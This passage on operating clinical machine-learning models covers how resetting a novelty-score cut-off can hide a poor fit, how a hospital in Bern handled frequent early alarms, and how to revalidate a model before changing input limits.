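The same mistake can happen with a novelty score. If a new hospital resets the cut-off to the 95th percentile of its own patients' scores, the software will refuse about 5% of patients, however unfamiliar their data is. With the original cut-off, it might refuse 30%, which would be inconvenient but would show that the model doesn't suit the hospital.

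Staff who see too many alerts will often ask for wider limits. The hospital should first fix data faults, remove repeated messages and look at which patients fail the input checks. In Bern, clinicians complained about frequent alarms from the model just after admission. In the logs, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at similar rates in patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. The team then reduced alerts by no longer sending doctors alarms from that hour, which restricted the model's use rather than extending it to more patients.

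*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) advises reassessing a model's performance after any retraining, change of threshold or change in how inputs reach it. Before changing a limit, the hospital can run the previous month's patients through the old and new checks and list those whose results differ. If widening the creatinine range would add 40 patients, a clinician can review their records and the training data on similar patients before approving the change.
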